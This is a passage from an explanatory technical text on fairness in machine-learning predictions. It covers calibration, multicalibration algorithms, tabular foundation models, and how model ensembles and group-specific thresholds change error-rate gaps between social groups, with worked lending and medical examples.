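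"On Fairness and Calibration" (2017) reports experiments on three data sets. In census data on incomes, the model's scores for people who earned over $50,000 could be adjusted to fall short of 1 by the same average amount for men and women, but the gap between men's and women's average scores grew among lower earners. In data on heart disease in 906 adults, the experiment weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms. The weighted error was already nearly the same for middle-aged and older adults, so equalizing it took little change.

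The third data set came from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts. ProPublica, an American news organization, had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend received higher average risk scores than white defendants who did not. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalize these averages while keeping the scores calibrated, because the average score of black non-reoffenders was higher than the reoffending rate of white defendants as a whole. Even giving every white defendant that rate as a score would not have closed the gap. Without calibration, both post-processing and training-time methods could match the error rates. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most useful change here would be to predict better for black defendants, using more data or more informative features.

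### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a whole group and wrong for a smaller group inside it. If 1,000 people are scored 0.3 and 300 of them turn out positive, the score is calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole. But the true rate could be 0.5 among 200 of them, say older women, and 0.25 among the other 800. The two errors cancel out when everyone is checked together.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out for every group on a chosen list:

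P(Y = 1 | S = s, person belongs to g) = s, for every score s and every group g on the list

The groups may overlap, so one person can count as a woman, as someone over 60 and as a woman over 60. The list of groups has to be limited. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect model is miscalibrated, such as all the people it gets wrong.

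The original multicalibration algorithm corrects scores repeatedly. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) describe a common version in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. It first rounds the scores to a limited set of values. For every combination of group and score, it then compares the score with the actual share of positives. It finds the combination with the largest discrepancy, changes those people's score to their actual rate, and starts again. The search has to be repeated because correcting scores for one group can make another group's scores less well calibrated.

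In the example, the first patch raises the scores of the 200 older women to 0.5. The other 800 people still score 0.3, which is now too high for them on average, so a second patch lowers their scores to 0.25. If the scores are probabilities of repayment and the threshold is 0.4, nobody passed before the patches and the 200 women pass after them. No single monotone adjustment could have separated the women from the others, because all 1,000 people had the same score.

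Each patch also makes the predictions more accurate. If people with score s have a true rate m, their average squared error is

m(1 − m) + (s − m)²

The first term depends only on the outcomes, so a patch leaves it unchanged and reduces the second term to zero. The total squared error across the 1,000 people starts at 210. The first patch removes 200 × 0.2² = 8 and the second removes 800 × 0.05² = 2, which leaves 200.

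The same calculation guarantees that the process ends. The magnitude of a violation is the size of the discrepancy multiplied by the share of the population it affects. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that correcting a violation larger than γ lowers the average squared error by more than γ². This error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/γ² patches, or 2,500 if γ is 0.02.

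Unlike the error-rate repairs described above, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies, though, because a multicalibrated score is calibrated in every group on the list. Wherever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the average errors must differ too.

### When does multicalibration help?

If each correction lowers the error, a model trained to have the lowest possible error might already be multicalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks. If a network is miscalibrated on some group that a small network can identify, attaching the small network as a patch produces a slightly larger network with a lower error. The lowest attainable error can drop noticeably at only a limited number of sizes, so at almost all other sizes the best network has no such miscalibration.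 The theorem assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size and that data is unlimited. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free."

Hansen and colleagues tested this question in practice in 2024. They used nine data sets: five tables of personal data (on incomes, bank marketing, credit defaults, mortgages and medical visits), two collections of text and two of images. For each they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, and left out groups smaller than 0.5% of the data. They compared ordinary training alone, ordinary training followed by a standard calibration method, and ordinary training followed by one of two multicalibration algorithms. The first algorithm was the original patching method. The second treats multicalibration as a game between two players, one choosing predictions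 and the other looking for groups where they fail. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, varying the settings and the amount of held-out data.

The measure of success was the calibration error of the worst-off group, roughly the average gap between the model's scores for that group and the group's actual rates. The table shows some of the results, each with the best settings found for the multicalibration algorithms.

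| Data and model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Patching | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, simple neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration generally brought no statistically significant gain. The difference between 0.086 and 0.076 in the first row is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On the mortgage data, however, multicalibration brought improvements of 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It also greatly improved models whose initial probabilities were poor, such as naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent), but isotonic regression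 often did nearly as well.

The patching method helped the larger language and image models more, reducing the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression still improved on ordinary training in four of the six experiments, and it gave the best result on the online comments. These larger models had at most 90 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models, so the results may not carry over to them.

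Multicalibration can still lower accuracy in practice, because cases held out for patching can't be used for training. On the mortgage data, the worst group's calibration was best when 40% of the cases were held out, while accuracy was best at about 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The algorithms also tended to fit noise and often needed a long search for good settings. Hansen and colleagues advise trying isotonic regression first, then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

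### Multicalibration by boosting

More recent methods replace the patches with boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Jin and colleagues feed the original score and the person's group memberships into trees that are two levels deep. A tree can check, for instance, whether the score is at least 0.3 and whether the person is over 60, and then adjust the score accordingly. Unlike patching, this doesn't require rounding the scores first. They proved that the result is multicalibrated if a second round of the procedure would barely lower the error, which was the case on all their data sets. The method matched or beat earlier multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text, and ordinary training alone was often not enough.

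*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require a list of groups. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method uses decision trees to find combinations where the scores are off. Correcting the scores for some combinations can disturb others, so each round takes the previous round's scores as an input. The procedure stops when the error on held-out cases no longer falls, and it leaves the original scores unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

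When Tax and colleagues measured multicalibration error across a very large number of possible groups, MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average on 11 public data sets. Jin's method reduced it by 12%, isotonic regression by 10% and the patching algorithm by 1%. The differences were smaller when they counted only the small set of groups that Hansen's team had defined. MCGrad then reduced the error by 54%, Jin's method by 51%, patching by 36% and isotonic regression by 16%.

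Tax and colleagues say that this contradicts two of Hansen's findings, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what they tested and how they measured it. They started from logistic regression on every data set, which leaves more to correct than a neural network does. Their measure divides the miscalibration by the amount expected from chance, so it reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration and grows with the size of the data set. Several of their data sets have more than a million cases, while Hansen's tabular data sets have between 10,000 and 200,000. On the two smallest sets, which Hansen's team also used, MCGrad's improvements were only 3% and 4%. Both studies are consistent with the idea that multicalibration helps when there are many cases and the original model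 has left clear errors in some groups.

MCGrad also runs on hundreds of models at Meta, where most of its developers work. In live tests it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% of them. These results show that multicalibration can work at scale without harming predictions, but the reported measures cover all users together, so they don't show whether any social group was treated better. According to Tax and colleagues, many of the engineers struggled to say which groups they should protect.

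*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) shows how flexible the trees must be for this kind of boosting to produce multicalibrated scores. The guarantee covers the worst group, not only the average one, though the scores still need to be rounded once at the end. The method doesn't remove the need for data. With standard patching methods, the number of cases required grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases. The best possible method would still need about 8 times as many.

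Checking the result is also difficult. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model is from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one. They constructed cases in which no finite sample is enough to estimate this distance, because an arbitrarily small change in one true probability makes the nearest multicalibrated model much farther away. A smoothed version of the distance avoids the problem. Practitioners use a simpler measure, the error of the worst group, which can be estimated, but a low value does not guarantee that a small change would make the model multicalibrated.

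All these methods use data on who turned out positive, which is often incomplete. An insurer may have a list of proven frauds and a much larger pile of claims that nobody has investigated. Futami and Ishida (2026) show in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* that this can be enough. Suppose 10% of 10,000 claims, or 1,000, are fraudulent. If 8% of the proven frauds come from young men with a score of 0.1, there should be about 80 frauds among all the young men with that score. If 400 young men have that score, the scores predict only 40 frauds, so the model underestimates their risk by half.

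In experiments, such estimates could track those made with full labels, and corrections based on them could improve even models trained on full labels. The method requires a reliable figure for the overall base rate and proven cases that are typical of all positive cases. If investigators look harder at one group, that group's share of proven frauds will be too high, and the correction will wrongly raise its scores.

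### Do newer models make calibration unnecessary?

Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables. To make predictions for a new task, they take past cases as input, the way a chatbot takes a prompt, and need no further training. Their broad initial training might make their scores calibrated and fair from the start.

Ebrahim compared three of these models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a version of logistic regression designed for small samples. In most of his 48 main scenarios, they were about equally well calibrated. With 3,000 past patients and an outcome that affects 3% of them, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and logistic regression each passed a basic test of calibration in at most half of the samples, while TabICLv2 passed in at most 3%. This was partly because TabICLv2 has a built-in temperature of 0.9, which makes its scores more extreme.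 In scenarios with 3,000 patients and an outcome that affects 10% of them, resetting the temperature to 1 removed about half of its error.

On real clinical data, none of the models stayed calibrated when applied to a population with a different event rate, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed this. This matters for fairness because social groups often differ in base rates too. A group that was rare in the training data is in a similar position to the new population, and recalibrating for it would require recorded outcomes from that group.

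A correction that works on average can still fail a subgroup. *TabReliBench* (2026) tested several post-training corrections to prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Some of these corrections adapt to a person's features, but none consistently fixed the intervals across models in the part of the data where the intervals missed the true value most often.

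These models don't automatically have smaller gaps in error rates either. Schiffman (2025), in *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, compared an earlier version of TabPFN with conventional models on three standard data sets. On the income data set, the true positive rates of men and women differed by 9.9 percentage points with TabPFN, 10.2 with logistic regression and 8.4 with CatBoost, a boosting method. Group-specific thresholds reduced these gaps to between 1 and 3 points. Schiffman calls this step "post-hoc calibration", but it changes only the thresholds, not the scores. His headline comparison, in which logistic regression is 3.4 times fairer than TabPFN, compares logistic regression with adjusted thresholds to TabPFN without them. With adjusted thresholds, TabPFN had a gap of 2.5 points, slightly smaller than the 2.9 of logistic regression.

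*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) also reports mixed results. On heart-disease data, TabPFN's gap in error rates was 0.04, compared with 0.18 for logistic regression. On law-school data, TabPFN's gap was larger, at 0.49 compared with 0.41. Better average predictions help when they remove errors for the worse-off group, which a user has to check by comparing results for each group.

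### Which unfairness calibration removes

Calibration within groups corrects scores that mean different things in different groups. Suppose applicants in group B with a score of 0.65 repay 75% of the time, while those in group A with the same score repay 65% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender rejects these group B applicants, even though they are more likely to repay than some of the group A applicants it accepts. Calibration raises their scores to 0.75, so they get loans and the lender earns an average of 0.5 units on each, which makes lending both fairer and more profitable in this example.

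Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that a system for selecting patients for extra care was calibrated differently for different races. When a hospital applies one threshold to such a system's scores, patients with equal needs can have unequal chances of getting care.

The correction can also go against the disadvantaged group. If applicants in group B with a score of 0.75 repay only 65% of the time, calibration lowers their scores to 0.65 and they no longer qualify for loans. Some of them would have repaid, so group B's true positive rate falls and the gap between the groups may widen. People who want equal error rates will consider this less fair, while those who want people with equal risks to be treated equally will consider it fairer. Calibration only ensures that the scores match the recorded outcomes, so if those records are biased against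 a group, the calibrated scores will be too.

Calibration also doesn't remove differences between groups in how well a model can tell their members apart. Multicalibration can separate the lender's 600 group-B applicants scored 0.5 only if some recorded feature, such as length of employment, distinguishes the likely repayers from the rest. Better information about these applicants would reduce both of group B's average errors while its scores stayed calibrated. Because group B currently has the larger average error among people who would repay, this would also narrow the gap between the groups on that measure, without discarding any of group A's scores.

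## Does averaging several models make predictions fairer?

Threshold adjustment and calibration work with the scores of a single model. Averaging several models can also improve how well the scores rank people within a group. Whether this helps the group for which the models perform worst depends on the kind of mistakes the models make.

### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose the lender trains three models on the same records. An applicant in group B has a true repayment probability of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. The models give her scores of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95. Their average is 0.8, which matches her true probability, but the lender would have refused her if it had used only the first model.

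A second applicant also has a true probability of 0.8, but the models give him 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. The average is 0.6, and the lender refuses him. All three models underestimate his probability, perhaps because the records leave out his second job, and averaging cannot correct a mistake they share.

For squared errors, there is an exact rule:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

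Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the models disagree. For the first applicant, the error after averaging is 0.015 − 0.015 = 0. For the second, it is about 0.042 − 0.002 = 0.04, so almost all of the error remains.

Taking a majority vote on yes/no decisions is less safe than averaging predictions. A vote strengthens whatever most of the models tend to do, so it can harm a group that most of them get wrong. Suppose three models each wrongly refuse 30% of the people in a group who would repay, and their mistakes are independent. The majority refuses someone only if at least two models do, so it wrongly refuses 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, of these people. If all three models refuse the same 30%, the vote refuses them too. If each model independently refuses 60% of the group's repayers, the vote refuses about 65%.

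*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) gives a condition, called competence, under which a majority vote has an error rate no higher than the average error rate of its members. The condition is that, for every t below one half, the share of members that are wrong falls between t and one half at least as often as it falls between one half and 1 − t. Most ensembles used in practice meet this condition, but an ensemble can meet it for the whole population and fail it within a small group.

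The decomposition by Chen and colleagues shows what this means for the gap between groups:

gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|

Averaging mainly reduces variance. If the group with the higher error also has the higher variance, perhaps because it had few training cases, averaging narrows the gap in error between groups. But it can also create a gap between groups whose errors were equal. Suppose group A has an error of 0.10 from noise and 0.06 from variance, while group B has 0.14 from noise and 0.02 from variance, so both total 0.16. An ensemble that removed all the variance would reduce the errors to 0.10 for A and 0.14 for B. Predictions would improve for both groups, but B's error would now be 0.04 higher than A's.

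### Large gains for the worst classes

Most research on this question concerns deep ensembles. Their members are usually neural networks with the same design and training data that differ only in random details, such as their starting values and the order of the training examples. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, tested such ensembles on two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using several network designs. For each design, they found the ten classes that a single network classified most accurately and the ten it classified least accurately, then measured how accuracy on those classes changed in an ensemble of 20. The table shows accuracy in percent, for one network and then for the ensemble.

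| Data and network | Ten worst classes | Ten best classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet9 | 51.3 → 58.4 | 90.8 → 92.2 | 72.2 → 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4 → 57.3 | 91.5 → 92.9 | 71.2 → 77.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet9 | 15.2 → 23.6 | 82.8 → 86.7 | 50.7 → 58.3 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 26.2 → 38.7 | 89.2 → 90.3 | 60.4 → 67.0 |

The worst classes gained the most percentage points in every row. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but the worst classes kept improving as the ensemble grew, in some cases up to 50 networks. Ko and colleagues therefore recommend using as many networks as possible.

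The proposed explanation for this pattern is that the networks disagree more on the classes with the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-100, two ResNet18 networks gave different answers for about 40% of the pictures in those classes and 8% of the pictures in the classes with the highest accuracy. The networks were often wrong about different pictures, so averaging their predictions could correct mistakes. Changing only the order of the training data produced most of this disagreement.

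However, how uneven the benefit looks depends on the measure. Ko and colleagues mainly report the ratio of the ensemble's accuracy to the single network's, which makes gains look larger in classes where the single network's accuracy is low. Measuring the share of mistakes removed gives a different result. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet9 ensemble removed about 15% of the mistakes in both the worst and best classes. On TinyImageNet, it removed 10% in the worst classes and 22% in the best. The worst classes gained more percentage points of accuracy largely because they had more mistakes to remove.

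Part of the gain is probably also a selection effect. A class may rank among one network's ten worst because that network happened to learn it badly, in which case almost any other network would do better on it. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the worst classes kept improving long after the first few networks were added.

The larger problem is that most of these "groups" are the categories the network is trained to recognize, not groups of people. Otters and lizards are among the worst-performing categories, and motorcycles and oranges are among the best. Social groups differ because a person's sex or race is usually not what the model predicts.

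Ko and colleagues trained 20 networks to tell blond from dark-haired people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 15% of the people are blond, and 6% of those are men, so blond men make up about 1% of the pictures. Accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4% with one network to 21.8% with the ensemble, while overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. The ensemble still misclassified almost four in five blond men. Most of these remaining mistakes look like ones the networks share, which adding more copies of the same network won't fix.

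Ko and colleagues also ran a small test on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000, and found none of the large gains seen on images. With ten simple neural networks, the true positive rate rose from 24.0% to 25.7% for black people and from 26.5% to 27.4% for white people. It rose by about one point for men and slightly less for women. With decision trees, it stayed at 52.5% for black people.

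### When the gap widens

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, studied groups defined by age, sex and race. They trained 1,000 networks, which gave five ensembles of ten for each combination of five network designs and four prediction targets. They trained some networks on FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs, to predict whether a person was at least 40, male or female, and white or non-white. For each prediction, the other two attributes defined the groups. They also tested these networks on a second collection, UTKFace, to see how the results changed with pictures from a different source. They trained the other networks on CheXpert, a large medical data set, to recognize chest X-rays with no sign of disease. In total, there were fifteen combinations of task and group.

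The ensembles predicted better in all fifteen cases, but the gaps between groups often grew, as these results for one network design show. Changes are in percentage points, from the average member to the ensemble.

| Photographs and prediction | Groups | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Men and women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace, age | White and non-white | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
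| FairFace, sex | Younger and older | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace, race | Younger and older | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| UTKFace, sex | White and non-white | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The equal opportunity gap grew in nine of the fifteen combinations, shrank in four and stayed the same in two. Several of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest increases were about twice the size of the largest decreases. The significant changes occurred mostly where single networks already had a substantial gap. They tended to be larger with bigger networks, and mixing networks of different sizes did not prevent them.

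The first row shows how better predictions can increase inequality. As the ensemble grew, the true positive rate rose for men but stayed the same for women. False positive rates fell for both, but more for women. As a result, women received fewer positive predictions, while the number for men hardly changed.

The equal opportunity gap in that row therefore deserves more weight than the demographic parity gap. It grew because the ensemble got better at identifying actual positives only among men, which is a real difference in who benefits. The demographic parity gap grew because the ensemble made fewer false positive predictions about women, which is hard to call unfair in itself.

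### Testing disagreement as the cause

Schweighofer and colleagues suspected that the group whose members' predictions differ most has the most to gain. To test this, they used a measure called predictive diversity. Let pₙ be the probability that network n gives to the correct answer in a particular case. For that case,

diversity = ln(average of pₙ) − average of ln(pₙ)

A group's diversity is the average of the diversity in each of its cases. If three networks all give the correct answer in a case a probability of 0.6, the diversity for that case is zero. If they give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average probability is still 0.6, but the diversity is about 0.10.

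This quantity equals the improvement that averaging brings in the logarithmic score, a standard measure of the quality of probabilities. A group with more diversity therefore gains more on that score. It doesn't necessarily gain more in accuracy or in its true positive rate, so experiments are still needed to show whether diversity explains the gaps. In the examples from FairFace, UTKFace and CheXpert, diversity differed considerably between groups where the ensemble changed the gap, and little where it didn't.

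To test the cause more directly, Schweighofer and colleagues built artificial groups from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The task was to tell shirts from T-shirts and tops. Each example joined two pictures. In one group, the same picture appeared twice. In the other, they showed different items of the same type, so one network could learn to rely on the first picture and another on the second.

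As expected, the networks disagreed more about the group with two different pictures. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but only that group improved significantly. The equal opportunity gap rose from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

A further experiment varied the amount of disagreement. The disadvantaged group got one picture and one square of random noise. The other group got the same, but with a second picture of the same type blended into the noise at a strength from 0, where the groups were equivalent, to 1, where the second picture was fully visible.

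| Strength of second picture | Accuracy gain from ensembling | Equal opportunity gap, single network | Equal opportunity gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 13.3 |

As the second picture became clearer, diversity in the advantaged group and the effect of ensembling on the gap both increased. This supports the explanation, but a clearer second picture also gives the networks more information, which is why the gap between the groups grows even for single networks. The experiment therefore changes diversity and information together. Plausibly, each network uses only part of the available information and the ensemble combines the parts, so a group with little information in its records has less to gain.

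### How every group can gain while the gap grows

The two studies' results mostly agree when each group is examined separately, although Ko and colleagues say that fairness "naturally emerges" from ensembling and Schweighofer and colleagues show that it can decline. In all fifteen of Schweighofer's combinations, accuracy rose significantly for both groups, and neither group had a significant fall in its true positive rate or a significant rise in its false positive rate.

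If an ensemble reduces the error rate from 20% to 15% in group A and from 30% to 28% in group B, the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 13 percentage points. The ensemble is fairer if fairness means a lower error rate for the worst-off group, but less fair if it means equal error rates.

The choice between these standards depends partly on what the prediction is for. A patient loses nothing when an ensemble makes another patient's diagnosis more accurate than her own. But when people compete for a fixed number of jobs, a larger improvement for one group can leave the other group with fewer jobs.

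The studies also differ in where the networks disagree. Ko and colleagues chose the classes that a network recognized worst, and the networks also disagreed most on those classes. A disadvantaged social group may not show the same pattern. When the networks predicted age from faces, there was more room to improve predictions for men, who were already the advantaged group. Anyone planning to use an ensemble can check this in advance by measuring disagreement within each group, ideally separately for actual positives and actual negatives.

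### Combining an ensemble with group thresholds

An ensemble that widens a gap can still be a better starting point for repair than a single model. Schweighofer and colleagues applied the group-specific thresholds of Hardt's method to their ensembles. They first required the gap to be no larger than the single networks' average gap on held-out cases. In one test, the task was to predict age on FairFace, with men and women as the groups. They set the thresholds separately for each criterion, and accuracy was the same in both cases.

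| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, average | 79.4% | 17.3 points | 15.3 points |
| Ensemble | 81.6% | 19.4 points | 17.1 points |
| Ensemble with group thresholds | 81.8% | 17.6 points | 15.7 points |

The thresholds brought both gaps almost back to where they were for single networks. Accuracy rose slightly because 0.5 had not been the best threshold for the ensemble.

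The ensembles also did well with a stricter target of 5 points. When the task was to predict sex and the groups were younger and older people, the single networks and the ensemble both had a demographic parity gap of 14.2 points. Group thresholds cut the ensemble's gap to 5.5 points and lowered its accuracy only from 91.3% to 91.1%. For single networks, the gap fell to 4.8 points and accuracy from 89.9% to 89.4%. The repaired ensemble was more accurate than the unrepaired single networks and had less than half their gap.

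Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to better calibration. A single network tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave about the same accuracy, and the best one varied from run to run. Averaging moves scores toward the middle when the networks disagree. If half the networks score a picture 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the ensemble scores it 0.5. Each group then has a clear best threshold that varies little between runs, and moving it changes the least certain decisions first.

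Calibration is probably not the whole reason, because recalibrating a single network adds no new points to any group's ROC curve. The ensemble can offer better combinations of true and false positive rates because it ranks cases better. Calibration also helps by making the right thresholds easier to find.

The repair worked less well when the new cases came from a different source. Schweighofer and colleagues applied the thresholds they had chosen on FairFace to UTKFace. With a target of 5 points, the demographic parity gap between younger and older people fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points for predictions of sex, and rose from 13.2 to 14.9 for predictions of race. Even without a change of source, a gap that starts below the target can grow, because the method maximizes accuracy within the permitted gap and does not minimize the gap itself.

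Changing the weights of the ensemble's members was less reliable. Schweighofer and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of weights for each of three tasks. On the chest X-rays, many of these sets gave better results than equal weights, but there was no dependable way to identify them in advance. Weights that did best on held-out cases brought no improvement on new ones. Giving more weight to members with smaller gaps also failed, because the results changed sharply with how strongly the weights favoured those members. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* reports more encouraging results, with adjustable trade-offs between fairness and performance for classification, regression and survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event.

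### Harder tasks and smaller groups

A group can have a high error rate because few training cases come from it or because its cases are harder to predict. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied both. They created artificial patients, male and female, healthy and ill, and trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values. They made women harder to predict by reversing some of their labels at random before training.

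Claucich and colleagues found that ensembles narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women and helped both groups at every level of label noise and every mix of men and women they tried. In one example, women made up 80% of the training cases and 40% of their labels were wrong. Moving from one network to 20 raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3%. Men, who were underrepresented, gained more than women, and the gap fell from 1.9 points to almost zero.

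This result may not extend beyond random label errors, which averaging handles well because each network fits them somewhat differently. If the labels were systematically wrong for one group, all the networks would tend to learn the same mistake, and averaging would preserve it.

Claucich and colleagues then trained networks on CelebA and CheXpert, again with men and women as the groups. On CelebA, men's hair colour was harder to predict even when both sexes were equally represented. Training on 80% men made the gap between the sexes 3.4 points smaller than training on an equal split, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. With that mix, ensembling raised accuracy by a further 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. The task was much more balanced than Ko and colleagues' because blond and non-blond people were equally common within each sex.

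The chest X-ray task was to find signs of cloudiness in the lungs, and the training set was 60% female. Accuracy was initially lower for women than for men, and it improved by 4.4% for women with 20 networks. The gap was smallest with three networks. With more, accuracy for women overtook accuracy for men, and a gap opened in the other direction. Both groups were still improving, so this is no reason to stop at three if the aim is accuracy for everyone. But adding more networks doesn't steadily equalize accuracy, even when the group that was behind gains most.

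The findings on the training mix also bear on upstream changes, because equal numbers may not produce the smallest gap when one group is harder to predict. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) examines when a group's share of the training data affects its results at all, and finds that this varies a great deal between models and groups. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred difficulty from the gap that remained with equal numbers, which could also arise if one group's cases were less varied. They used only two real data sets and grouped people only by sex, which is too little to show how common a narrowing gap is, especially compared with Schweighofer's fifteen combinations.

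### Ensembles built to be fair

Developers can make each member of an ensemble meet a fairness requirement before combining the members, instead of repairing the finished ensemble. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) did this for medical images, where data on small groups is often scarce. Each of the 21 members was trained on a different part of the data, and the remaining part was used to set that member's fairness adjustment. The members' votes then determined the ensemble's prediction. Because the members shared a pretrained image-processing network, running the ensemble took little more computing power than running a single model.

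The method also predicts each patient's group from the image, so it doesn't need a group label for new patients. This makes it partly a training-time method and partly post-processing, and someone who can see only a vendor's final scores cannot use it.

Rystrøm and colleagues prefer to require a minimum true positive rate in every group rather than equal rates across groups. If fewer than 10% of patients are ill, a model that declares everyone healthy has high accuracy and equal true positive rates, but it misses every ill patient. Rystrøm and colleagues prove that if each model in an ensemble reaches a minimum rate in every group, the ensemble's vote will reach it too, provided the ensemble is competent among the ill patients of each group. When the models' mistakes are independent, a minimum rate above 50% is enough to ensure that competence.

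By the same arithmetic as for the three lending models, if 21 models each independently detect 60% of the ill patients in a group, the majority vote detects about 83%, but if each detects only 40%, the vote detects about 17%. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so both effects will be weaker. Still, in tests on two collections of skin images, groups with detection rates below 50% did not meet the competence condition.

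The guarantee for equal opportunity is weaker. Even if every member treats the groups almost equally, the vote may help one group more than another and reopen the gap. And with few patients, a member that passes 50% on the held-out cases may fall below it on new ones. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If a group has m ill patients in the held-out data and n in the new data, the rate to require is

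0.5 + ½ · z · √(1/m + 1/n)

where z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. With 60 ill patients in each set, the required rate is 65%. With 1,000 in each, it is 54%.

The researchers set a series of minimum true positive rates between 50% and 100%, found the best accuracy each method could reach at each minimum, and averaged the results. On a set of skin images with only 60 positive cases in the smallest group, their ensemble averaged 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single network. On another skin data set, with 94 positive cases in the smallest group, the advantage over an ordinary ensemble was much smaller, at 71.1% against 69.8%.

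These experiments also tested an ordinary ensemble with group thresholds, the combination that had worked for Schweighofer and colleagues. On the first skin data set, the thresholds improved the ordinary ensemble's result only from 57.0% to 58.9%, and on the second they slightly lowered it. On eye images used to detect glaucoma, the ordinary ensemble had an equal opportunity gap of about 6 points across racial groups, and adding group thresholds widened the gap to more than 11 points. The ensemble of fair members reduced the gap to below 5 points and lost less than one point of accuracy. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the thresholds need a large held-out set to correct unfairness reliably, and the smallest group in the glaucoma data had only 399 positive cases.

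## Is repair after training less accurate than building fairness into training?

On small medical data sets, an ensemble of models trained to be fair did better than an ordinary ensemble with a separate threshold for each group. This might suggest always building fairness into training when a developer can still retrain the model. Theory gives some support to this view, because in some cases repair removes nearly all of a model's usefulness, while training for fairness would have kept most of it.

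### A case where the repair fails completely

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which group membership predicts the outcome better than anything else. The paper's variables are abstract, but they could describe a lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 900 would repay, and in group B only 100 would. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether they have savings. In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay have savings, and 80% of those who would default have none.

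| Group and savings | Applicants | Would repay | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, savings | 740 | 720 | 0.97 |
| A, no savings | 260 | 180 | 0.69 |
| B, savings | 260 | 80 | 0.31 |
| B, no savings | 740 | 20 | 0.03 |

A classifier trained only for accuracy approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. It therefore approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, regardless of savings. It classifies 90% of applicants correctly, but its true and false positive rates are both 100% in group A and 0% in group B, the largest possible gaps.

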